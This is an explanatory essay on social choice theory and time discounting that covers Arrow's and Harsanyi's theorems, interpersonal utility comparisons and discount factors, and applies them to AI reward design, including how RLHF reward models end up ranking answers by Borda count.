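# Choosing for people who value different things, and valuing payoffs in the far future

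## Utility, agreement and discounting: the basic ideas

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences. The theory of discounting concerns how much a benefit should count when it comes later rather than now. Both matter to anyone who decides for other people, such as a parent, a finance ministry or a programmer who sets a machine's goals.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob, and sees no reason to assume that the two are equally patient. Suppose the robot has one free afternoon and can dig a vegetable garden, cook an elaborate dinner or clear out the garage. Alice most wants the garden, which yields nothing until summer. Bob most wants the dinner, and he wants it tonight. Whoever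 programs the robot has to decide how much each person's wishes count, and how much a benefit next summer counts compared with one this evening.

### From a ranking to a measure of strength

A preference ordering ranks options from best to worst and may contain ties. Alice ranks the garden above the dinner and the dinner above the garage. Decision theorists usually assume that orderings are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. They also assume that orderings are transitive, so someone who prefers the garden to the dinner and the dinner to the garage also prefers the garden to the garage.

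The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay a dollar to swap his computer for one he prefers. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends up with C and $97.

Completeness is harder to defend. In another example from the same entry, Kay considers neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. She doesn't consider them equally good either, because then a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday, and it doesn't. People who rate AI outputs generally have no way to record a judgement like Kay's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects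 that data collectors make raters pick one of two outputs, which builds completeness into the data.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists call the utility ordinal if the numbers show only the order of preference. If Alice prefers the garden to the dinner and the dinner to the garage, then 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences exactly as well as 100, 2 and 1. Ordinal utility is enough for choices between certain outcomes, but not for choices that involve risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is now higher than the first.

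Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure strength of preference by using risk. Suppose Alice can have either the dinner for certain or a lottery that gives her the garden with probability *p* and the garage otherwise. We adjust *p* until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens at ¾, then on a scale where the garage has utility 0 and the garden has utility 1, the dinner has utility 0.75, the same as the lottery (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1). The lottery's value is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. According to the orthodox theory of rational choice under uncertainty, people should prefer the option with the highest expected utility.

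Utility that measures strength in this way is cardinal. Like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, it has no natural zero or unit, so the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Setting the garage at 1 and the garden at 5 would put the dinner at 4 and describe Alice's preferences just as well. In general, multiplying all her utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences they describe. It also keeps the ratios between gaps the same, so on either scale the step from garage to dinner is three times the step from dinner to garden.

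### Two people and one decision

The missing unit causes little trouble when only Alice matters, but it becomes a serious problem when Bob matters too. Suppose he ranked the three jobs as she does and gave the same answer to every lottery. The garden might still mean far more to her. Her options might range from miserable to wonderful, while his range only from bad to slightly less bad, and their choices among lotteries would not reveal the difference.

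The claim that Alice gains more from the garden than Bob loses by missing his dinner is an interpersonal comparison, and it needs some basis beyond their separate preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of gains and losses from comparisons of levels, such as the judgement that Bob is worse off than Alice to begin with. A rule that adds up utilities relies on comparisons of gains and losses, while one that favours whoever is worst off relies on comparisons of levels.

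Both are aggregation rules, procedures that turn many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice. Majority voting is another, and so is dictatorship, in which one fixed person's preference always decides. Even small cases allow many rules. If two people each vote for one of two options, there are four possible patterns of votes. A rule can assign each pattern a win for either option or a tie, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the idea to AI. An AI system selects one output out of many for any given input, so its designers can treat it as a rule for choosing on behalf of everyone with a stake in the output. Many current systems ignore those people's preferences, which the paper compares to an extreme form of dictatorship.

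The least controversial requirement on such a rule is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. If Alice and Bob both prefer the dinner to a tidy garage, the robot should not clear the garage while the dinner is available. The principle does not settle the choice between the garden and the dinner, where they disagree, and most of the difficulty in social choice lies in such cases. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining rankings and John Harsanyi's theorem on combining utilities start from different assumptions about how much information a rule may use when people disagree.

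### Payoffs that come later

The simplest way to value a stream of payoffs over time is to shrink each one by the same proportion for every period of waiting. The discount factor, written γ, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to the same payoff now. A stream that pays r₀ now, r₁ next period, r₂ the period after and so on is then worth

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a payoff ten periods away is worth about 35% of the same payoff received now, and one fifty periods away is worth about 0.5%.

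*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two people who differ only in patience. Alice and Bob run a hotel. If they leave it alone, each earns $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million in the first year and earns $6 million every year after that. Alice's yearly discount factor, γ, is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓. In millions of dollars, leaving the hotel alone for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob. Expanding at once is worth −1 + 6γ/(1 − γ), which is 11 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Alice therefore wants to expand and Bob doesn't.

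Adding the two values gives 13 for expanding at once and 13.5 for never expanding, so choosing the plan with the higher total would mean never expanding the hotel. But doubling all of Alice's numbers would describe her preferences equally well, and expansion would then have the higher total, 24 against 22.5. The sum is meaningless until someone decides how a unit of Alice's utility compares with a unit of Bob's.

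### Four reasons to count a later payoff for less

A single discount factor can reflect several different motives. Ahmed (2018) separates them in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, using the example that nearly everyone prefers $100 now to $100 in a year.

One reason to prefer $100 now to $100 in a year is that people can invest it at a positive interest rate and have more than $100 by then. An extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so people who expect to become richer have reason to want the money now, when it will benefit them more. A later payment also might never arrive, or might arrive too late to be useful, for example because the person has died or the government has imposed currency controls.

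Someone is impatient in the strict sense if they want a good sooner even though it is certain to arrive and certain to be worth exactly as much to them whenever it comes. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which such a person discounts wellbeing merely because it comes later.

The distinction between discounting money and discounting wellbeing matters because most reasons for discounting money don't apply to wellbeing. Nobody can put wellbeing in a bank, and a unit of it is by definition worth as much as any other unit. A person can therefore discount money steeply and wellbeing not at all. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, distinguishes the weight given to wellbeing at a later time from the amount of consumption that society should be willing to give up today for one more unit of consumption later. Governments need a figure of the second kind, called the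 social discount rate, to judge projects such as dams and power stations. Some economists use the Ramsey rule to calculate it from impatience and growing wealth, while others infer it from market returns. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, trace decades of controversy over the figure to this split between ethical and market-based approaches.

The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to including the return on investment in a discount for time. His example is an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. If nobody builds it, people will enjoy the countryside in every future year. They cannot reinvest that enjoyment, so they may lose no return by having it later. Parfit advised counting opportunity costs directly, where they exist. That seems right as bookkeeping, and the same advice works for risk and growing wealth. An analyst who accounts for each separately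 can see how much of a discount remains to be explained by impatience.

### Plans that come apart

A plan is time-consistent if it is best today and is still best when the time comes to carry out its later steps. If someone decides in January to start saving for retirement in June, but in June prefers to indulge one last time and start in December, the plan is not time-consistent.

A single person with a constant discount factor avoids such reversals. Seen from today, a payoff in six months has γ times the weight of the same payoff in five months. Five months later, a payoff next month still has γ times the weight of the same payoff now. Reversals require a discount rate that changes with how far away the payoff is. The common form is present bias, which is extra impatience about delays that start now.

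Ahmed shows how this can leave someone worse off. His example is a different Alice, who expects 60 units of wellbeing on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. When Wednesday is two days off, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. When Wednesday is tomorrow, she values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday. Her preferences over what lies ahead follow this same pattern every day, a property called time invariance (Ahmed calls it "stationarity"). On Monday she gladly gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday she gladly gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. By acting on her own preferences, she ends up with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

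### What the author of an AI objective has to decide

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. A reward function defines the objective by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Training searches for a policy that collects as much expected reward as possible. The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. Designers may set it as a fixed number of steps or let the discount factor, γ, determine it. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 10 in total when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective horizon about ten times longer.

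The household robot needs a single number for each possible action. Because that number has to reflect both Alice's wishes and Bob's, it includes an exchange rate between them, whether or not the programmer thought about one. Giving their wishes equal weight also sets an exchange rate. Similarly, valuing future payoffs as much as present ones still uses a discount factor, γ = 1.

The question of how to weight different people's utilities arises in practice with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers typically train these models on conversations with a single user and reduce human preferences to one reward score. Their formula for serving several people is a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits set by rules on authority and privacy, and the weights come from outside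 the system. They tested 26 models on tasks with such rules already in place. Nearly all carried out instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%. These figures measure how accurately the models follow a given order of priority, which is a separate problem from how to choose that order.

### Facts, values and time

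Alice and Bob's disagreement about the garden may be about a fact. She expects forty kilos of tomatoes, and he expects slugs to eat them all. Evidence could settle this disagreement, at least in principle. People can also agree on a choice while holding different beliefs. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning, and their agreement is then a poor reason to let them fight.

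They may agree on what the harvest will be but value it differently, because Bob doesn't much care for tomatoes. Measuring the soil won't resolve this difference, so the programmer again has to make interpersonal comparisons of utility.

Or they may expect the same harvest, like tomatoes equally, and differ only in how much August matters to them in March. When people discount the future at different rates, the gap between their valuations grows with the delay. In the hotel example, a dollar due today counts the same for both owners, but a dollar due in one year counts twice as much for Alice as for Bob, and a dollar due in five years counts 32 times as much. If an agent adds up their discounted payoffs, Bob's preferences have a real influence on its choices about the next year or two, but Alice's almost entirely determine its choices about the distant future.

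## Combining rankings and combining utilities: the theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi

Alice and Bob could ask the robot to hold a vote. Two voters who disagree always tie, so suppose that their lodger, Carol, votes as well. They rank the three jobs from best to worst as follows:

- Alice: garden, dinner, garage
- Bob: dinner, garage, garden
- Carol: garage, garden, dinner

Alice and Carol outvote Bob to put the garden above the dinner. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to put the dinner above the garage. But Bob and Carol outvote Alice to put the garage above the garden, so the majority's preferences run in a circle, even though no individual's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century, and economists call such circles Condorcet cycles.

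A cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the outcome. Suppose the robot holds a vote between two of the jobs, then another between the winner and the third. If it starts with the garden against the dinner, the garage wins the final vote. If it starts with the dinner against the garage, the garden wins, and if it starts with the garage against the garden, the dinner wins.

### Arrow's theorem

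Condorcet and his successors mostly examined voting methods one at a time. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must produce a result for every possible combination of individual rankings. With three options there are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations. This excludes rules that work only when people's tastes are similar.
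- *Social ordering.* The result must always be a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. Together with unrestricted domain, this excludes majority voting on pairs, because of cycles like the one above.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y. This excludes a ranking that custom has fixed in advance, whatever people want.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There must be nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, for every pair of options and every combination of rankings.
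- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If each person ranks x against y the same way in two combinations of rankings, the collective ranking of x against y must also be the same in both. This excludes points systems such as the Borda count, where moving a third option up or down someone's list can reverse the result for x and y.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

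The proof examines which groups can determine the collective ranking. A group is decisive on a pair of options if the collective ranking of that pair matches the members' ranking whenever they all agree and everyone else disagrees with them.

A group that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for x over y. Let its members rank x above y and y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The collective ranking puts x above y because the group is decisive, and y above z because everyone agrees. By transitivity, it also puts x above z. The outsiders may rank x and z either way, and by independence the collective ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two. So the group is also decisive for x over z, and similar steps cover every other pair.

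Any decisive group of two or more people also contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Alice and Bob are decisive together, and take the three rankings that produced the cycle. Alice and Bob both prefer the dinner to the garage, so the dinner is above the garage in the collective ranking. If the garden is level with the dinner or higher, it is also above the garage, and Alice has prevailed on that pair against both of the others. If the garden is below the dinner, Bob has prevailed on that pair against both of the others. Either way, one person is decisive on one pair and therefore on every pair. The same argument splits larger groups. Everyone together is decisive by weak Pareto, so splitting the group repeatedly leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

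Relaxing the conditions has drawbacks. Allan Gibbard showed that if ties need not be transitive, the remaining conditions allow only rules under which some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member of that group has a veto. Independence is more disputed. It implies that a collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US election should ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. But rules that use such information tend to give voters an incentive to misreport it.

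Restricting the domain works better in some settings. Suppose three bears must agree on how hot to make their porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it gets from that temperature in either direction. Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. Here that is Baby's warm porridge. Black's result doesn't apply to the household's three jobs, because they don't lie along any such scale.

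### What rankings leave out

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one job to another. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) argues that this lack of information produces the impossibility. Arrow's conditions together also prevent a rule from considering what the options consist of, so it can't favour a transfer of money because the recipient is poor. The spreading step in the proof shows how this happens, since a group that is decisive about dinner is also decisive about everything else.

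Sen proved that the impossibility still holds if we replace the rankings with cardinal utilities, which measure strength of preference, but cannot compare one person's utilities with another's. Under independence, a rule that compares x with y may use only each person's utilities for x and y. Suppose Ann's are 10 and 6. Her zero and unit are arbitrary, so 1 and 0 describe her preferences equally well, and so does any other pair of numbers in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the order of her utilities, and Arrow's proof applies again.

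Interpersonal comparisons remove the impossibility, and they needn't be precise. If people can judge only who is worse off than whom, a rule that favours the worst-off person can still meet all of Arrow's other requirements. Rough comparisons of gains and losses can also settle some questions. In Sen's example, the Emperor Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, found that even when both gains and levels of well-being are comparable, the feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

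Another way around Arrow's impossibility theorem is to have everyone grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", then rank the options by their median grades. This satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards can differ without limit, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

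### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi approached the problem through risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
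2. The social ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, it is at least as good socially. If someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better socially.

The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence, a different condition from Arrow's, requires that if one prospect is better than another, it is still better after both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

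From these premises it follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where each u is one person's utility, each w is a positive weight, and any added constant makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum of utilities using an example in which two people share out fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and a strawberry is worth 0.3 to Bob. The social value is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The problem is to find the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

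A coin toss could decide which fruit Ann and Bob get in two ways. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the either-or toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by the Pareto premise the tosses are equally good socially.

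Because the social ranking obeys expected utility theory, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its two results. The two coconuts count for 0. It follows that

value(apple, strawberry) = value(apple, coconut) + value(coconut, strawberry)

Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the Pareto premise, value(apple, coconut) is then 0.6w, where w is the social value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Similarly, value(coconut, strawberry) is 0.3v, where v is the social value of giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. The answer is therefore 0.6w + 0.3v.

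The derivation doesn't determine the weights w and v. Since two bananas have the value 1, the weights must add up to 1, but they could be ½ and ½ or 0.99 and 0.01.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't conflict with Sen's result because Arrow's independence condition doesn't apply to it. Harsanyi starts from one fixed set of preferences and shows that some weights exist for it, without requiring the weights to follow any particular pattern when people's preferences change.

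### Objections to the premises

Many critics have attacked the premise that social rankings should obey expected utility theory. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, made the best-known objection. Suppose a doctor has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients, Ann and Bob, and giving it to either would be equally good. According to expected utility theory, tossing a coin is then exactly as good as giving the dose to Ann, because both results of the toss have the same value. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

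Harsanyi defended the premise in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He argued that people deciding on behalf of society should meet standards of rationality at least as high as those they apply to their own affairs. This is a weak reply to Diamond, because there may be nothing unfair about how a person treats her own possible futures, but Bob has a complaint if nobody considers him for the medicine.

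A better reply starts from the moment when the coin has landed in Ann's favour. If tossing is always better than just giving Ann the dose, the doctor should toss again, and keep tossing for ever. The obvious reason to stop is that Bob has already had his chance. That makes "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the dose without one" different outcomes with different values. The philosopher John Broome responds to Diamond in this way, by counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Expected utility theory then allows the doctor to prefer the toss. The drawback is that the theorem requires a ranking of all mixtures of outcomes, including strange ones such as a guarantee that Ann will win a fair toss.

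The Pareto premise faces an objection from equality. In the fruit example, the joint toss treats Ann and Bob alike however the coin lands, whereas the either-or toss always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has reason to prefer the joint toss, but the Pareto premise implies that the two tosses are equally good. This objection is about how people end up, while Diamond's is about their chances beforehand. I don't consider either a refutation, but anyone who accepts one of them should reject the sum.

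The premise also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and the case for it weakens when people agree only because their beliefs differ, as the duellists do.

### Is the weighted sum utilitarian?

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accept that Harsanyi derived a sum, but deny that it is a sum of wellbeing. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between risky prospects, and nothing in the proof connects them to wellbeing.

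Harsanyi's formula and traditional utilitarianism can recommend different societies. Suppose wellbeing has a natural unit, and Ann and Bob are both cautious, so that the utility revealed by their choices is the square root of their wellbeing. Each would rather have 36 units for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, because √36 = 6 and the gamble's expected utility is only 5. Now compare a society where Ann has 100 units and Bob has none with one where both have 36. Total wellbeing is higher in the unequal society, by 100 to 72, so traditional utilitarianism recommends it. With equal weights, the sum of utilities is higher in the equal society, by 12 to 10, so Harsanyi's formula recommends that one.

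Harsanyi thought Sen's position was utilitarianism in disguise. If Sen agreed that society should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, Harsanyi saw no point in refusing to call them measures of welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi more carefully in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, where she compares wellbeing with the size of a cube. A cube "twice as big" as another might have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She thinks it was similarly unsettled, before decision theory, what it meant for one gain in wellbeing to be twice another, and that Harsanyi gave this a precise meaning that fits ordinary usage.

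If Greaves is right, the square-root example wrongly assumes that wellbeing has its own natural unit. Anyone who believes that introspection or psychology can supply such a unit will still think Sen has a substantive point. Greaves does accept the separate criticism that the theorem supports only a weighted sum of wellbeing and gives no reason for equal weights.

### The weights decide the answer

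Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between three options, X, Y and Z, with these utilities:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Raw sum | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Ann, rescaled | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rescaled sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

X has the highest total when the raw utilities are added. Economists often rescale, or normalise, utilities so that each person's worst option has the value 0 and their best has the value 1, and Y then has the highest total. Rescaling doesn't change Ann's or Bob's preferences, but it makes one of Bob's original units count as much as five of Ann's. X has the highest total when one of Bob's original units counts for less than four of Ann's, Y when it counts for between four and six, and Z when it counts for more than six. All three choices are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem.

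Normalising treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone, which is hard to defend when one person has far more at stake than the other. It also makes the choice depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose we add an option that gives Ann 0 and Bob −8, which both of them consider worse than X or Y. Bob's scale now runs from −8 to 2, so his rescaled utilities for X, Y and Z become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The totals are 1.8, 1.5 and 1, so X wins instead of Y.

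Harsanyi argued for equal weights by adding a symmetry condition, under which everyone's utility counts alike. He also imagined an impartial observer who must choose between societies, with an equal chance of being each person in the chosen society. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility. Both arguments work only if people's utilities can already be compared. In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi explains that we make such comparisons through empathy, by imagining that we have another person's tastes, upbringing and circumstances and asking how satisfied we would be. He admits this relies on an assumption nobody can test directly, that people are psychologically much alike once we allow for their known differences. But he points out that we rely on the same assumption when we believe other people have feelings at all.

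### Sums, products and the worst off

Two other rules choose Y even from the raw numbers. Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility. The lowest utilities are 0 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z. The product rule multiplies the utilities, which gives 0, 6 and 0. (Applied to gains over what each person would get without an agreement, it becomes the Nash bargaining solution.)

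The rules depend on different features of the numbers:

| Rule | Original numbers | Bob's numbers multiplied by 5 | 10 added to Bob's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | Y | X |
| Maximin | Y | Y | X |
| Product | Y | Y | X |

The product doesn't need comparable units, because multiplying Bob's numbers by 5 multiplies every product by 5, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. But unlike the sum, it needs a meaningful zero for each person.

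The philosopher John Rawls used a thought experiment much like Harsanyi's impartial observer, but argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose by maximin. Harsanyi considered this irrational. In the example, maximin would still choose Y if X gave Ann a million units instead of ten, so a small benefit to Bob would outweigh a benefit of any size to Ann.

Maximizing the sum of utilities also has troubling results. Sen points out that it gives less income to people who are bad at turning income into utility, for example because of a disability. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her income, and Bob, who is disabled, gets half as much utility from the same income. If they have 100 units of income to share, the sum is highest when Ann gets 80 and Bob gets 20. The product is highest when each gets 50. Maximin gives Ann 20 and Bob 80.

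### Malicious preferences and expensive tastes

So far every preference has counted, whatever its object. Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain one unit of utility from watching a man suffer, and he would lose 500. His suffering would then raise total utility by 500. Harsanyi rejected this conclusion and excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation. He argued that a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but that the hostile part of that person's character has no claim to be considered.

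The exclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, appealing as it is. Suppose a sadist prefers one prospect to another and nobody else cares which happens. Harsanyi's Pareto premise then makes the prospect the sadist prefers socially better. To avoid this, Harsanyi has to apply the premise to preferences already cleared of malice, and clearing them requires a moral standard from outside the theorem. Pitis, who applies the theorem to artificial agents, requires only that society be indifferent when everyone is indifferent. This allows negative weights, so society may prefer the opposite of what a sociopath wants. But a negative weight is harsher than an exclusion, because it applies to all of the sociopath's preferences, including harmless ones about food or music.

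Adding up utilities also gives people with many friends more weight than people with none. If Ann wants Carol to do well, Carol's good fortune counts once through her own utility and again through Ann's. Excluding every preference about other people's lives would solve this problem but would disregard much of what people care about most.

Some preferences cause problems without being malicious. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man who deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and vintage claret, and then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. Suppose Bob is this man, and gets half as much utility as Ann from any income because ordinary food bores him. The figures are the same as before, so maximin again gives him 80 units and Ann 20. Many people who would support that division for a disabled Bob would reject it for a Bob with expensive tastes. A rule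 that depends only on utilities must divide the income the same way in both cases.

The opposite problem arises when people learn to want very little. Sen describes destitute labourers and subjugated housewives who adjust their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small things. Measured by utility, they may seem to be doing well even though they remain deprived. Rawls proposed comparing people by their share of general-purpose resources instead, which would deny the claret drinker his extra money. But a disabled person with the same resources as others may still be able to do much less. Sen therefore prefers to compare what people are able to do and be.

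## What an AI system learns from raters who disagree

A planner has to choose a rule for combining what different people value, such as a sum, a product or maximin. Developers who train a language model on many people's judgements also combine them by some rule, but the usual one came from statistics, where it was meant to recover one true ranking from noisy measurements. It treats disagreement between two people as noise.

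The most common form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers collect choices from many raters and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

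P(a rater picks x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Here r(x) is the score of answer x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, a computer minimises a loss, to which each comparison contributes

log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

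A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the chosen answer scores 3 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if the rejected answer scores 3 points higher.

In the last step, developers train the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's score and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. When k is large, a small difference in score greatly changes how often the model gives one answer rather than another.

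### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to one prompt. They rank them from best to worst as follows:

- 55 raters: A, B, C
- 45 raters: B, C, A

Raters prefer A to B by 55 to 45, and A to C by the same margin. Everyone prefers B to C.

The Borda score of an answer is its average win rate against the others. For A this is (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55, for B it is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, and for C it is (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225. B therefore wins the Borda count, the points system that Arrow's independence condition excludes.

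Reward learning also puts B first. If we fix A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 63% of the time (actually 45%), A beats C 73% of the time (actually 55%), and B beats C 82% of the time (actually 100%). All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's average win rate is right. For example, B's predicted average is (63 + 82)/2 = 72.5%, which is its Borda score.

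*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores always rank answers by Borda score when data are unlimited and each answer can have any score. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in one answer's score does not change the loss. The effect of such a change is proportional to the gap between the answer's predicted and actual average win rates, so at the minimum the two rates must be equal. If we count each answer as tying with itself, the predicted average is the same increasing function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

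Further training strengthens B's lead. If the model starts by giving the three answers equal probability, B's share rises to 55% with k = 1 and to 99.5% with k = 10.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Supporters see this as a way to compromise, while critics complain that it rewards blandness. The result also depends on a seemingly routine data-cleaning step. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. The method then ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so A wins.

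### Near-duplicate answers

Nobody in the example ranks A between B and C, so C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45, but adding this worse version of B makes B the winner.

Voting theorists call near-identical options "clones". Clones matter for language models because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. The number of versions in the data depends on how developers generated and filtered the answers, as well as on what raters want.

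In the example, every rater notices which version is better. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit can also shift when raters barely distinguish the copies, however similar the copies are. In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The fitted reward model scored romantic descriptions highest, but adding near-copies to the data made it score descriptions of art highest. The experiment used one prompt and no human raters, so it doesn't show how often clones change the result.

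Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. If we picture the possible answers as points on a map, an answer's weight is the share of the map that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A new copy takes most of its share from the original and little from the rest. They prove that the weighted fit is stable if raters' preferences change smoothly across the map. Someone still has to draw the map by deciding which differences between answers count as large.

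### Overruling a unanimous preference

When scores are unrestricted, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. But a reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. This means the preferred answer may no longer get the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature by a fitted weight and adds up the results, can give the higher score to the answer that every rater considers worse.

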